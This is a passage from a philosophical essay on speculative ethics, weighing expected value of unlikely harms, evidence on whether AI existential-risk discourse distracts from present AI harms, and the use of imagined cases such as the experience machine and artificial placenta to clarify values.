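The obvious case for premise 1 is that research aims at things that do not exist yet, and most basic research has no probable application. A research council that could consider only probable results could say little about whether a project was worth pursuing. But Nordmann had described two ways of giving guidance without speculating. Ethicists can study what is already present while a technology is emerging, such as whether scientists make honest promises and whether funders distribute research money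 fairly. Or they can wait for questions to arise, as some did with the toxicity of nanoparticles, which then led to a useful debate about how to govern risk. So restricting ethicists to probable results would still leave science with some guidance, though not on what a line of research might eventually bring. Waiting also has a drawback when products are already on sale, as some nanotechnological products were.

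Premise 2 is easier to defend, because the likelihood of many outcomes depends on whether people work on them. Someone who called for the end of the Atlantic slave trade in 1750 was describing an improbable future, which became more probable partly because people argued for it. If she had considered only likely futures, she would have written about conditions on the ships instead. Similarly, once people have made a disaster unlikely, a rule of attending to likely outcomes would require them to stop, even if their continued work keeps it unlikely.

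These premises are enough to defeat a ban on speculation. But Nordmann and Rip had asked only for less of it, so the case against them depends mainly on the conclusion. Part of that conclusion is very plausible, namely that ethicists can study speculative scenarios without wasting their time, and can waste it on technologies already in wide use. If the complaint is about waste, we should ask how much good the work does, which depends only partly on how likely the scenario is. The other part, that people should *maximise* what is most valuable, is a much larger claim, and Roache does not need it to answer Nordmann.

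Roache sets aside Nordmann's other two complaints, that speculation presents remote possibilities as foresight and that some questions about altered humans are unintelligible. She says in a note that neither makes a compelling case by itself, and that the second problem arguably does not exist, though she had no space to explain why. Her conclusion therefore answers only the complaint about scarce attention. But the complaint about false foresight matters more to her proposal than she allows, because if promoters make a remote possibility look imminent, people who are trying to maximise value will put too much effort into it.

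### Expected value and what effort can change

The usual way to combine value and likelihood is to multiply them, which gives an expected value. The philosopher John Broome applies this to climate change in *A Small Chance of Disaster*. If the world warmed by 10°C, most of Antarctica would eventually melt and the sea would rise by about 70 metres. The human population would collapse, and we would quite possibly become extinct. Broome thinks this outcome is unlikely but may still matter more than what is likely to happen.

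The example of 10°C of warming is awkward for Nordmann, who exempted climate forecasts from his critique because they continue an established trend. That trend is a good reason to expect some further warming, but the main reason to think about 10°C is how bad it would be.

Suppose an ethicist must choose between two dangers. One is a faulty medical device that will probably harm a small number of people, and the other is an improbable accident that would harm a great many. The numbers here are invented:

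| | Likely small harm | Unlikely large harm |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 90% | 0.1% |
| People it would harm | 1,000 | 10 million |
| Expected number harmed | 900 | 10,000 |
| Probability after a year's work | 60% | 0.099% |
| Expected number spared by the work | 300 | 100 |

The unlikely danger has about eleven times the expected harm, so ranking the two by likelihood would misrepresent how much is at stake. But the ethicist should still work on the device, because a year of her time spares three times as many people there. To spare as many by working on the unlikely danger, she would have to lower its probability to 0.097%. That means removing 3% of the danger instead of 1%, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure the difference.

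The answer also depends on what other people are doing. If a second year's work on the device lowered the probability only from 60% to 50%, it would spare 100 people, no more than a first year on the accident would. Early work on a problem is often the most useful, so a field in which a hundred people study radio tags and nobody studies grey goo might benefit from moving one of them to grey goo. Comparing expected values will therefore usually favour a mixture of topics, and it does not support a general rule for or against speculative ones.

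### Probabilities that nobody knows

The table uses invented numbers, and the main difficulty is that for many speculative dangers nobody can supply real probabilities for the first row. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, make this objection to estimates of existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. They quote the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is very worried about the risk, as saying that there are no actuarial statistics for it, as there are for asteroid strikes, and no precise physical model that could rule it out.

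If all we know about the accident is that its probability lies between one in 100 and one in a million, the expected number harmed lies between 100,000 and 10. The figure for the medical device, 900, falls within that range, so we cannot tell from the comparison which danger is worse. Better information would therefore be valuable, and an ethicist might reasonably spend her first months finding out how likely the accident is. Some measures help whatever the probability is. Jecker and colleagues mention a method from hazard analysis in which risk is the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, so people can reduce a risk by preparing for crises in general.

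Before the Large Hadron Collider started up, the physicist Frank Close called the idea that it could end the world "ridiculous". An Oxford ethics blog post, *Three arguments against turning the Large Hadron Collider on*, replied that a very low probability is not a sufficient reason to dismiss a risk with such enormous stakes.

This is correct if we go by expected value, but the same reasoning can also lead to strange conclusions. With eight billion people alive, a one in ten billion chance that everyone dies amounts to less than one expected death. If we also count the loss of ten thousand trillion people who might have lived in the future, the expected loss is a million lives. Anyone who can describe a sufficiently terrible outcome could then argue that it should take priority over every ordinary harm, with no evidence except that the outcome is not quite impossible. Asking how much a given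 piece of work would change the probability doesn't fully solve the problem, because when the stakes are this large even an absurdly small change will seem worth making.

The debate on precaution covers rules for acting without reliable probabilities. In that debate, Roache objects that a rule limited to "credible" threats would exclude dangers that ordinary cost-benefit analysis includes.

### Wanting, fearing and misjudging

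People's estimates of likelihood are also unreliable in predictable ways. Roache notes that our judgement of whether something will happen depends partly on whether we want it to, and partly on whether the activity behind it is voluntary, familiar and apparently under control. Nordmann's campaigners for immortality, for example, may think it likely partly because they want it. If such people supply the probabilities, an expected-value calculation will reflect their hopes.

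Bias can also work against speculation. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, argues that psychological biases help explain why governments neglect rare catastrophes, which are very likely in the long run if nobody acts. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war is 1% a year. A government in office for five years faces a risk of about 5%, which it may be tempted to leave to its successors. If 20 governments in a row do the same, the risk over the century is about 63%.

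Broome gives another reason to expect understatement. Climate scientists face organised denial and don't want to look alarmist, so they may say less about the worst outcomes than their evidence supports.

These biases are at least as much of a problem for Nordmann's side. Anyone who wants ethicists to keep to likely developments has to say which developments are likely, and relies on the same judgements to do so. An expected-value calculation at least makes the estimate explicit, so others can challenge it.

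### Whether to maximise

Even if we knew the probabilities exactly, Roache's conclusion would be controversial, because many moral philosophers deny that we should always maximise value. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, find that this disagreement underlies the dispute between people who study AI's present harms and people who study its existential risks. Those who study existential risks mostly express utilitarian values and want to protect the interests of as many people as possible, including future generations, while those who study present harms tend towards prioritarian or egalitarian values, which give more weight to people who are already badly off.

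The difference can change the result of a calculation. Suppose that a year's work on the unlikely accident would spare 500 people rather than 100, while a year on the medical device would still spare 300. A utilitarian would work on the accident. But if the device mainly harms poor patients, and we count each harm to them twice, the 300 count as 600 and the device comes first, even though the probabilities haven't changed.

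Jecker and colleagues object that maximising can seem to justify sacrificing the rights of living people for a distant goal. It also requires us to be impartial between strangers and those close to us, whereas the southern African ethic of *ubuntu* can allow some partiality towards people living now. They add that if AI wipes out humanity, the people who never exist as a result are not wronged. If we accept this last point, it removes most of the enormous numbers from the calculation, but the eight billion people who would die still count.

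Roache could reply that "what is most valuable" need not mean total happiness and could include fairness. That would satisfy egalitarians but not people who think certain acts are wrong however much good they do. She would be safer claiming only that when two problems are equally likely and equally easy to work on, the one with more at stake deserves more attention. Most moral theories can accept this, and it is enough to show that likelihood alone should not decide which problems get attention.

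### Does one worry crowd out another?

The arguments so far depend on the empirical claim that attention to a remote scenario takes attention away from something else, which nobody tested in the original dispute. In 2021, Hazem Zohny pointed out that a Google Scholar search finds far more about "human enhancement" than about "poverty ethics" or "preventable disease ethics". But people who write about poverty may well call their subject global justice or development, and a search for "poverty ethics" would miss their work.

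There is more evidence about AI, because the same complaint became prominent there after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Jecker and colleagues argue that existential risk makes headlines, people then give it disproportionate weight, and this diverts attention from harms such as biased medical algorithms, misinformation and the loss of privacy. They also see a conflict of interest when technology executives lead the public debate, since their companies profit from AI.

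The evidence Jecker and colleagues give does not fully support their conclusion. They cite a *Nature* poll of 1,600 scientists about the use of AI in research, in which 69% worried about reliance on patterns without understanding and 58% about entrenched bias. Any reading these scientists had done about extinction had apparently not distracted them from bias. Jecker and colleagues also complain that discussions of AI risk rarely mention other threats to humanity, but the 2023 statement on extinction risk that they quote, signed by many AI leaders, names pandemics and nuclear war in its only sentence. They conclude that we should take existential risk seriously alongside other concerns, which is compatible with most of what Roache says.

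### What the survey experiments found

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about existential risk makes people care less about AI's present harms. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

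Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about either the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. ChatGPT was used to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in content but not in tone. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be. Not every study included every question.

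The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines on the average rating. The P value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because the researchers ran many tests.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| AI can cause existential harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
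| AI can cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI can cause immediate harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate harms are likely | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate harms are likely | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harms would be significant | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate harms would be significant | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. Nearly all their effects on people's views of immediate harms were either upward or too small to distinguish from chance. Participants consistently thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

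The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The critics would predict such a fall, and it occurred on the question closest to their complaint. Study 3 did not reproduce it. Its figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely, at least among Americans. A small fall is still possible, as is an effect specific to Britain, where half of the Study 2 sample lived.

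A bigger limitation is that participants could rate every danger nine out of ten, while a committee with one grant to award has to choose. Participants also read a handful of headlines once, which is very different from years of news coverage. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems, which is a better summary than the paper's title. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, went further and took the study to show that the claim of distraction is untrue.

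There is also some doubt about how much these messages influence the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for advocacy organisations, argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, talk of extinction seems unlikely to draw much public attention away from other issues.

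### Research money and legislators' time

The critics are often more worried about institutions than about public opinion. Bristow and colleagues report that these critics think existential risk has distracted regulators, academics and funders, helped its proponents recruit students and place sympathetic people in influential positions, and shaped how governments respond to AI. All of this could happen without any change in public opinion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, therefore treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence only against distraction in individuals, and leaves open the questions of funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

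Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examine the institutional version. They reconstruct it from the popular media rather than from Jecker's paper, and find four effects that critics attribute to talk of existential risk:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- Technology executives dominate policy discussions while arguing for self-regulation.
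- Companies direct public debate towards future risks.
- Politicians focus their bills on future AI.

The next step in the argument is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract from anything. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than warnings about extinction do. Executives are prominent in policy debates, but executives were also prominent in debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. For politicians, Swoboda and colleagues cite the governor of California, Gavin Newsom, who signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

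Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported", which seems fair, but an unsupported claim may still be true. Their Californian example is weaker than it looks, because legislators had already spent time on the bill before the governor vetoed it, and nobody knows what they would otherwise have done with that time. They also allow that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, cleaning biased or toxic material out of training data may help with present harms but do little about existential ones. It may be relevant that one of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

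In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), who says his sympathies lie mostly with research on existential risk, explains why growing attention to AI safety could either reduce or increase attention to AI ethics. He asks us to imagine two neighbouring fields that draw on the same pool of attention. Suppose AI ethics has 80 units of attention and AI safety has 20, and safety's amount then doubles to 40. If the pool is fixed at 100, ethics falls to 60. But if the excitement about safety brings new people to the whole subject and the pool grows to 130, ethics rises to 90. Ethics loses attention only if the pool grows by less than 20 units.

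Häggström cites two preliminary studies from 2023 which suggest that the pool of attention can grow. Grunewald found that after publicity about existential risk surged that spring, various measures of attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially over the rest of the year. Friedrich found in an experiment that people who had first read about AI safety were more supportive of work on problems in AI ethics. Häggström thinks that these studies do not settle the question but make the critics' certainty premature.

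Swoboda and colleagues also rely on Grunewald, so the two papers are not independent on this point. The explanation they used against the critics applies equally to Grunewald's result, since ChatGPT made people interested in everything about AI in 2023, and attention to ethics might have risen even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. A better test would compare funders that started programmes on existential risk with similar funders that did not, to see whether those that started them cut their grants for work on present harms. Even then, we would need to know whether the money for existential risk would otherwise have gone to AI at all, because a donor who worries about extinction might have funded work on pandemics instead.

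The trade-off also matters less where the same work serves both purposes. Huw Price, a philosopher who helped to lead Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asks in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) why we shouldn't care about both short- and long-term risks and the connections between them. Attention is still limited, but the connections may be real. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes how the harms of existing systems could make other existential risks worse. Jecker and colleagues give one such example, in which misinformation about disease makes a pandemic more likely. Work on misinformation would then reduce both a likely harm and the risk of an unlikely catastrophe.

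Häggström thinks that crowding-out may matter less than whether the existential risk is real. If it is a ghost story, as one critic called it, even a little attention is too much, but if it is real, trying to silence people who work on it is a serious mistake. His argument is close to Roache's view, but it leaves out how much the work can achieve. Häggström writes that nobody has presented a convincing plan for giving superintelligent AI goals compatible with ours. That could mean that another year of work would achieve almost nothing, or that the most useful work is still to be done.

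## Imagined technologies as tests of values

People have to know what they value before they can give their scarce attention to what is most valuable. Roache thought that speculating about incredible scenarios was one of the best ways to find out, and Nordmann had already conceded much of this. Near the end of his 2007 paper, he says that philosophers take improbable scenarios seriously enough to learn from them, and even to discover values that might guide later decisions, but not seriously enough to believe them. He suggests asking whether people who could have any body and mind they liked would pick roughly the ones they already have. He compares such questions to fiction. Readers of a novel don't ask whether its events are likely, so they can give their whole attention to who they are and who they would like to be.

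In the later paper *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, Nordmann complains that Roache had counted thought experiments as speculative ethics. He had used the term only for reasoning that starts from a "what if" and ends by preparing for its effects. Both sides therefore accept imagined cases but disagree about how much anyone can conclude from one.

### How a clarifying case works

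Value clarification means using an imagined case to find out what we value and why, whether or not the case will ever occur. The usual procedure resembles a controlled experiment:

1. Pick a feature that might matter morally.
2. Describe two situations that differ in that feature and, as far as possible, in nothing else.
3. Ask what you think of each.
4. If your judgement changes, name a principle that would explain the change, and try it on further cases.

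In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine. Neuropsychologists stimulate the brain of a woman floating in a tank, so that it feels to her as if she is writing a great novel or making a friend. Another woman really does these things and has the same experiences. If experience were all that mattered in life, their lives would be equally good. Anyone who would refuse to enter the tank for life seems to care about something else as well, such as actually writing the novel.

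Someone who refuses to enter the experience machine may have reasons other than valuing reality. She might worry that the machine would break down, or dislike large changes. One way to check is to reverse the case, much as Bostrom and Ord did when they tested for status quo bias. Suppose she learns that she has been in the tank for years and can leave it for a real life about which she knows nothing. If she would refuse to leave as well as to enter, she may be attached to whatever life she has rather than to reality. Neither version of the case requires anyone to believe that the machine will be built.

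### The artificial placenta

In *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, Johnson and Romanis (2023) defend speculation against pressure from funders and universities, who increasingly want bioethics to change policy or medical practice. Johnson and Romanis report that work with such effects can earn a university six or seven times as much money as its publications. Their main example is the artificial placenta, a device that would let a fetus grow outside the body. No existing version could replace pregnancy, and they insist that ethicists should say so.

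An abortion normally both ends a pregnancy and causes the death of a fetus, so people who defend a right to abortion rarely need to say which of these it is a right to. Suppose that doctors could instead move the fetus to an artificial placenta, with no more pain or risk to the woman than an abortion would involve. Some defenders will say that she may no longer insist on the fetus's death, which suggests that they based the right on her control of her own body. Others will say that she still may, so they must think that the right covers something more, perhaps the choice not to become a biological parent. The case does not settle who is correct, but it reveals a disagreement that they might not have known they had.

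Peter Singer and Deane Wells suggested in 1985 that an artificial womb could offer a compromise by letting women end their pregnancies without the fetus dying. Romanis and Claire Horn later objected that this treats abortion as a problem to be solved, when one could equally start by regarding it as healthcare. Removing a fetus alive and intact would also probably require a bigger operation than an early abortion, so in practice the procedure would change as well as the outcome for the fetus. Accepting the compromise in the imagined case therefore does not commit anyone to accepting it for an operation that surgeons could perform.

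Other writers have used imagined technologies to show how easily the effect of some abortion laws could change. Where a woman may have an abortion until the fetus could survive outside the womb, a machine that kept younger fetuses alive would shorten the time she has, even though nothing about her or the fetus would be different. If it seems absurd that a woman should lose a right because a hospital has bought new equipment, that is a reason to doubt that survival outside the womb was ever the right test.

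Doctors and lawyers often describe pregnancy as a conflict between the interests of the woman and those of the fetus. Romanis and colleagues argued in 2021 that staff who think this way might use an artificial placenta to control how women behave, for example by pressing a woman who smokes to give up the fetus for its own protection. They conclude that people should now stop describing pregnancy as a conflict. Horn imagines the device in a health system that already treats women unequally, where white women can choose which risks to take in becoming a parent and black women are coerced into gestation outside the body.

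Unlike the earlier arguments, these last two depend on facts about how hospitals would behave. Someone who doubts that race affects the care of pregnant women has no reason to change her mind because of Horn's imagined hospital. The evidence has to come from existing hospitals. Johnson and Romanis say that imagined technologies "magnify" present problems, which seems the right word, provided that other evidence has shown that those problems exist.

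### Three roles for speculation, and the conditions

Johnson and Romanis give speculation three roles, one of which is to reveal present problems. Another is to prepare for practical work, either by finding questions worth asking or by settling basic issues before they become urgent. They mention the Moral Machine, a website where people decide whether a driverless car that cannot avoid everyone should hit, for example, a toddler or an elderly person. They think ethicists must do such work before companies release the cars.

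They also claim that Nozick's machine prepared the way for present questions about life online. In 2019, American men who played games spent an average of 2.88 hours a day on them, and women 1.51. But the connection between gaming and the machine is looser than they suggest, because people who play games know they are playing, stop for dinner, and often play with real friends. Nozick deliberately left all of this out, so a person who would refuse the machine has learned very little about whether to spend her evening on a game.

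The remaining role is inquiry for its own sake. Before an election, ethicists can work out what doctors should do about abortion under a conservative government and under a liberal one, without knowing which will win. Johnson and Romanis think ethicists can treat remote technologies in the same way, so long as there is a practical question about what somebody ought to do. They count "Ought we to embrace a future of radically altered humans?" as practical, but assign "would such a future be good?" to theoretical ethics.

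They attach several conditions to all this:

- Ethicists should say that they are speculating, about what and why, and should know the science well enough to say what is possible. Many do not, partly because a problem that sounds pressing is easier to publish.
- They should not treat a technology as inevitable, and should say how their work bears on whether anyone ought to develop it. Opponents of a technology break this rule too. One critic of genetic enhancement assumed that it would become powerful and privately sold, and therefore that an underclass of unenhanced people would quickly emerge.
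- They should state the values they start from, as people who proposed the artificial placenta as a compromise on abortion mostly failed to do.

The demand for honesty about the science is close to what Grunwald asks of explorative philosophy, and it answers the complaint about foreshortening. The demand about values matters especially here because an ethicist who builds her own values into a case without noticing may later mistake them for something the case revealed.

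Replying to Nordmann and Rip in *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, the philosopher Diane Michelfelder gives three reasons to keep speculating. Speculation can bring out values that people would otherwise ignore, suggest new ways to frame an issue, and, perhaps most importantly, let people ask questions that nobody would otherwise ask. She draws on the history of environmental ethics. A famous example of a neglected value in that field comes from Richard Routley, who imagined the last person on Earth destroying every plant and animal before he dies. He harms no other human being, so anyone who thinks he acts wrongly must believe that nature matters for some reason besides its use to people. Michelfelder's reasons depend largely on the claim that people would miss such values and questions without speculation. This is hard to check, since people might have come to the same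 value by looking at a polluted river.

### What short cases leave out

Critics often object that short imagined cases leave out the things that matter. Johnson and Romanis discuss a case that the philosopher James Rachels used in an argument about euthanasia. Smith drowns his six-year-old cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but when he enters the bathroom his cousin slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. The motives and results are identical, but Smith kills his cousin while Jones lets his die. Rachels expected readers to find the two men's conduct equally bad, and concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself. He argued that if doctors may withhold treatment from a dying patient, they may also hasten the patient's death.

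But the bathroom case contains no doctor, no patient who wants to die, and none of the trust between them. The argument also moves from two acts that are both wrong to two that might both be permissible. The difference between killing and letting die could matter a great deal to a conscientious doctor, even if Jones's wickedness keeps us from noticing it in his case. Johnson and Romanis reply that one can put the missing details back one at a time. If our judgement changes when Jones becomes a doctor whose patient has asked to die, we learn that this detail matters. People using the method can therefore correct its omissions, but only if they take the trouble to do so. Johnson and Romanis accept that an author has to explain why a principle drawn from the bathroom case should hold in a hospital.

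In *Stable Strategies for Personal Development*, Stoner (2020) recommends longer cases, which science fiction writers have already supplied. His example is a 1988 story by Eileen Gunn about Margaret, an office worker who wants to be the boss. With her employer's support, she buys a genetic enhancement called the No. 2 Insect Option. Her tongue turns into a stiletto and she grows compound eyes. She eventually bites off her manager's head and considers this a useful career strategy.

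Stoner expects readers to agree that buying the product was a mistake that left Margaret worse off, even though it does exactly what she paid for. Her ambitions suit her badly, and the better she gets at pursuing them, the less likely she is to outgrow them. He thinks most of us are in her position. Psychologists have found that people of all ages believe they changed a lot in the past and will change little in future. At 16, Stoner would have accepted enhancements that made him better at soccer and less curious about everything else, but he gave up the sport before he was 18. He concludes that radical enhancements would probably make us worse off even if they worked perfectly.

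The story is convincing about Margaret, but it applies to the rest of us only if real enhancements would fix people's aims in place. The Insect Option does so because Gunn wrote it that way, and a treatment that made people more curious might do the opposite. Stoner considers the objection that a very long life would suit almost any aims, and answers that narrower enhancements will probably come first. He may be right, but his forecast does not come from the story.

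He draws three rules for speculative ethics from his approach. Ethicists should examine values rather than write policies for machines that don't exist. They should reason from cases rather than a checklist of principles, because nobody can apply principles without facts that are not yet available. And they should take their cases from good fiction, whose writers may have spent years imagining how people would live in changed circumstances. He supports the first rule with a 1999 prediction by Francis Collins, who directed the Human Genome Project, that by 2010 a walk-in clinic could find early heart disease from a patient's genes and prescribe drugs to match. Because no such clinics had appeared by then, ethicists who drafted rules for them wasted their time.

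This conflicts with the view of Johnson and Romanis, who think it worth asking how to regulate the technologies of a future with radically altered humans. Stoner's position seems stronger, because a regulator needs to know what a device does, who sells it and how it fails, and if the device is imagined, its author has to invent those details.

Fiction has its own disadvantage as evidence about values, because a reader of a rich story can't easily tell what she is reacting to. Her judgement that Margaret has made a mistake may come from disgust at insects, dislike of large companies, or the murder. Stories also depend on trouble, so they may over-represent inventions that go wrong. It is probably best to use both kinds of case, a story to reveal a value and a short variation to test it. For example, we could ask whether we would still think Margaret was worse off if she had bought only a good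 memory and a calm temper, and these had trapped her in the same job.

### When the facts behind our concepts change

A deeper objection comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who remarked that it is as if our concepts involved a "scaffolding of facts". Shopkeepers can price cheese by weight because a lump of cheese stays the same size. If lumps grew and shrank for no reason, weighing them would be pointless. Words such as "birth", "death" and "parent" may similarly depend on facts, and if a philosopher imagines a world without those facts, we may have no basis for judging what she describes.

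Something like this has happened with a real technology, the ventilator. Before doctors had ventilators, a patient's breathing, heartbeat and brain activity all stopped at about the same time, and "dead" covered all three. Once ventilators could keep the heart going after the brain had stopped, people no longer knew whether to call the patient dead. Ibo van de Poel uses brain death, the early pregnancy test and the contraceptive pill as historical cases to argue that technologies disrupt morality partly by creating this kind of uncertainty.

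The artificial placenta would also disturb the concept of "birth". A fetus inside it would have left its mother's body without starting to breathe for itself, and we don't know whether to say that it has been born. Because many legal rights begin at birth, we then have to ask which part of being born confers them. A case that disturbs one concept can teach us something in this way, but stories about uploaded or merged minds tend to disturb dozens at once, which leaves us with little to reason from.

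Another reply depends on the purpose of the imagined case. Johnson and Romanis quote the philosopher Adrian Walsh, who says that if an argument relies on a general principle, we may test that principle against any possible situation, however bizarre. Such a test is fair when someone claims that a principle has no exceptions, but it is less helpful to someone who wants guidance, because she needs a case whose facts mostly match those she will face.

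### Imagining ourselves as other than we are

Nordmann's third complaint is that we cannot imagine being radically different. Whenever we try, he says, we are already part of what we imagine, and even a person who wishes she had no body is wishing for something better for *herself*. He admits that it is easy to want to compose like Beethoven, but thinks this is because we know that people usually get there through education, practice and absorption in music.

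If the complaint were true without qualification, it would also rule out the question that Nordmann recommends, because people cannot ask whether they would choose themselves more or less as they are without some idea of the alternatives. His later paper suggests a narrower version of the complaint. In it, he distinguishes saying that an imagined future *is* a different world from saying that someone is imagining a different world *here*. People in a real future would have grown up with its technologies and would judge them by values that we do not have, so he thinks it paternalistic to judge for them. But when we only imagine another world, we can look at it as tourists do and consider whether we would like any of it at home.

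Value clarification concerns the tourist's question, so the narrower complaint does not apply to it. A reader of Gunn's story only has to understand an ambition she may well share and trace its consequences, which she can do without knowing what it is like to see through compound eyes.

The complaint still has some force against anyone who claims to know that life would be good, or bad, for a radically altered person. There is no one to ask what being radically enhanced is like. People often choose to become parents without knowing what that will be like either, but they can ask people who already have children. We can reasonably conclude that *we* would not trade friendship for a thousand years of life, but it is much harder to say whether someone who had never wanted friends would be missing anything.

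The charge of paternalism seems less serious. Engineers who bury nuclear waste are deciding for people whose values they don't know, but leaving the waste where it is would also be a decision. Since we will affect future people whatever we do, we need some view of what would be good for them, even if we hold it modestly.

### Technologies that change the values we judge them by

The Dutch philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra has raised a related problem that does not require radically altered humans. In *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change* (2013), he argues that technologies change the values people use to judge them. He says people follow moral routines in everyday life until a new device makes something possible that a routine does not fit. People then start to argue, and eventually they may settle into a new routine.

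When the contraceptive pill came to the Netherlands, religious authorities warned that it would make women licentious. Sexual morality did change, but Swierstra thinks most of his readers would not call the change a corruption. A newer product, a capsule of artificial blood, lets a bride appear to be a virgin. It helps her satisfy an old norm, but it may also help to undermine that norm, as one religious authority complained.

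This matters for value clarification because someone who had imagined the pill in 1950 and carefully examined her reaction would have learned what she valued then, which might have been a poor guide to what she or her daughter would think in 1975.

The evidence for such changes is suggestive but not very strong. *Understanding value change* calls the pill's effect on sexual morality "(alleged)", and *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* notes that scholars had not rigorously investigated technology's role in moral revolutions. The pill spread while much else was changing, including women's education and the authority of the churches. *Understanding value change* also distinguishes a change in people's values from a change in what is really valuable. Perhaps the pill merely removed a practical reason for an old norm, and people then noticed that they had no other reason for it. If so, a good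 thought experiment could have shown them this before the pill existed.

### Techno-moral scenarios

Swierstra and his colleagues responded to the problem by letting morality change within the imagined case. Boenink points out in *Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality* that most tools for anticipating a technology's effects measure risks to health, safety and the environment, and that even those that cover social roles and norms don't allow for changes in morality. In *Exploring techno-moral change*, Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink (2009) propose writing alternative stories of the future to inform public debate. Arguments about new technologies tend to recur, such as the claim that nobody can stop progress, so they use these familiar arguments to work out what people would disagree about and how their morality might change.

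Swierstra and Keulartz, in *Obesity in 2020*, show the method at work on genomics, the study of an organism's complete set of genes. They published their scenarios in 2011, and built them as follows:

1. They list *trends*, which are developments probable enough to assume in every scenario. Theirs include an ageing population.
2. They choose a *driver*, an uncertain development that makes the scenarios differ. Theirs is whether genomics will lead only to better prevention of obesity or also to a cure in the form of a pill.
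3. They put the same questions to each scenario. What does the technology make possible? What new rights and duties does it create? Who is now responsible, who pays, and how do people's identities and ideas of a good life change? They also ask who would resist.
4. They practise "moral agnosticism", which means that they write each scenario from the viewpoint of the morality that has come to dominate in it, without judging that morality.

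In the scenario called "Health as merit", the narrator looks back from 2020 with satisfaction. Genetic tests show people which diet and exercise suit them, though there is no pill. Because people can now prevent obesity, they have a duty to do so, and those who fail lose their claim on other people's help. The few whom no treatment can help must follow a strict regime before applying for support, in case they are pretending. Some young "bon vivants" object to having to think constantly about their health, and the narrator expects them to regret it.

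Most readers will dislike this society, although each step towards it looks fairly reasonable. The narrator reports that once people knew their own risks, they asked why they should pay for others whose risks were different. This suggests that we are willing to share medical costs partly because we don't know who will need the money. The scenario tests values because a reader who finds that troubling has to ask whether she supports shared insurance out of solidarity or prudence.

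The scenarios were only moderately accurate as forecasts. Genetic tests had not transformed dieting by 2020. American regulators approved semaglutide for weight loss in 2021. The drug is effective, but it is a weekly injection that imitates a gut hormone and did not come from genomics, and many patients regain weight after they stop taking it. After the approval, people argued about willpower and about who should pay, much as the scenarios suggested they would, but they were already arguing about both in 2011.

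Nordmann thinks no one could do much better. It is hard enough to judge what might plausibly happen in the world we know, and the writer of a techno-moral scenario has to do so for a future that is itself only more or less plausible. Nordmann calls this task "plausibility squared" and considers it impossibly difficult. He would rather treat such stories as proposals for other ways of living. He seems to be right for the purpose of testing values, because "Health as merit" raises the same question about solidarity whether or not its genetics is correct.

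Moral agnosticism also has a drawback. It stops writers from condemning changes simply because they are new, but it leaves open whether the society of 2020 is better or worse than ours. Readers have to decide that using values they know may change. Swierstra recommends "moral resilience", meaning being firm and flexible at once. This is good advice, but it does not specify which values to be firm about.

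### Why a clear value is not a forecast

Someone who would refuse to enter the experience machine would refuse whether the chance of anyone building it were one in two or zero, so her answer is not evidence of how likely it is to be built. In a calculation of expected value, an imagined case can help us decide how good or bad an outcome would be, but we need other evidence to estimate the outcome's probability.

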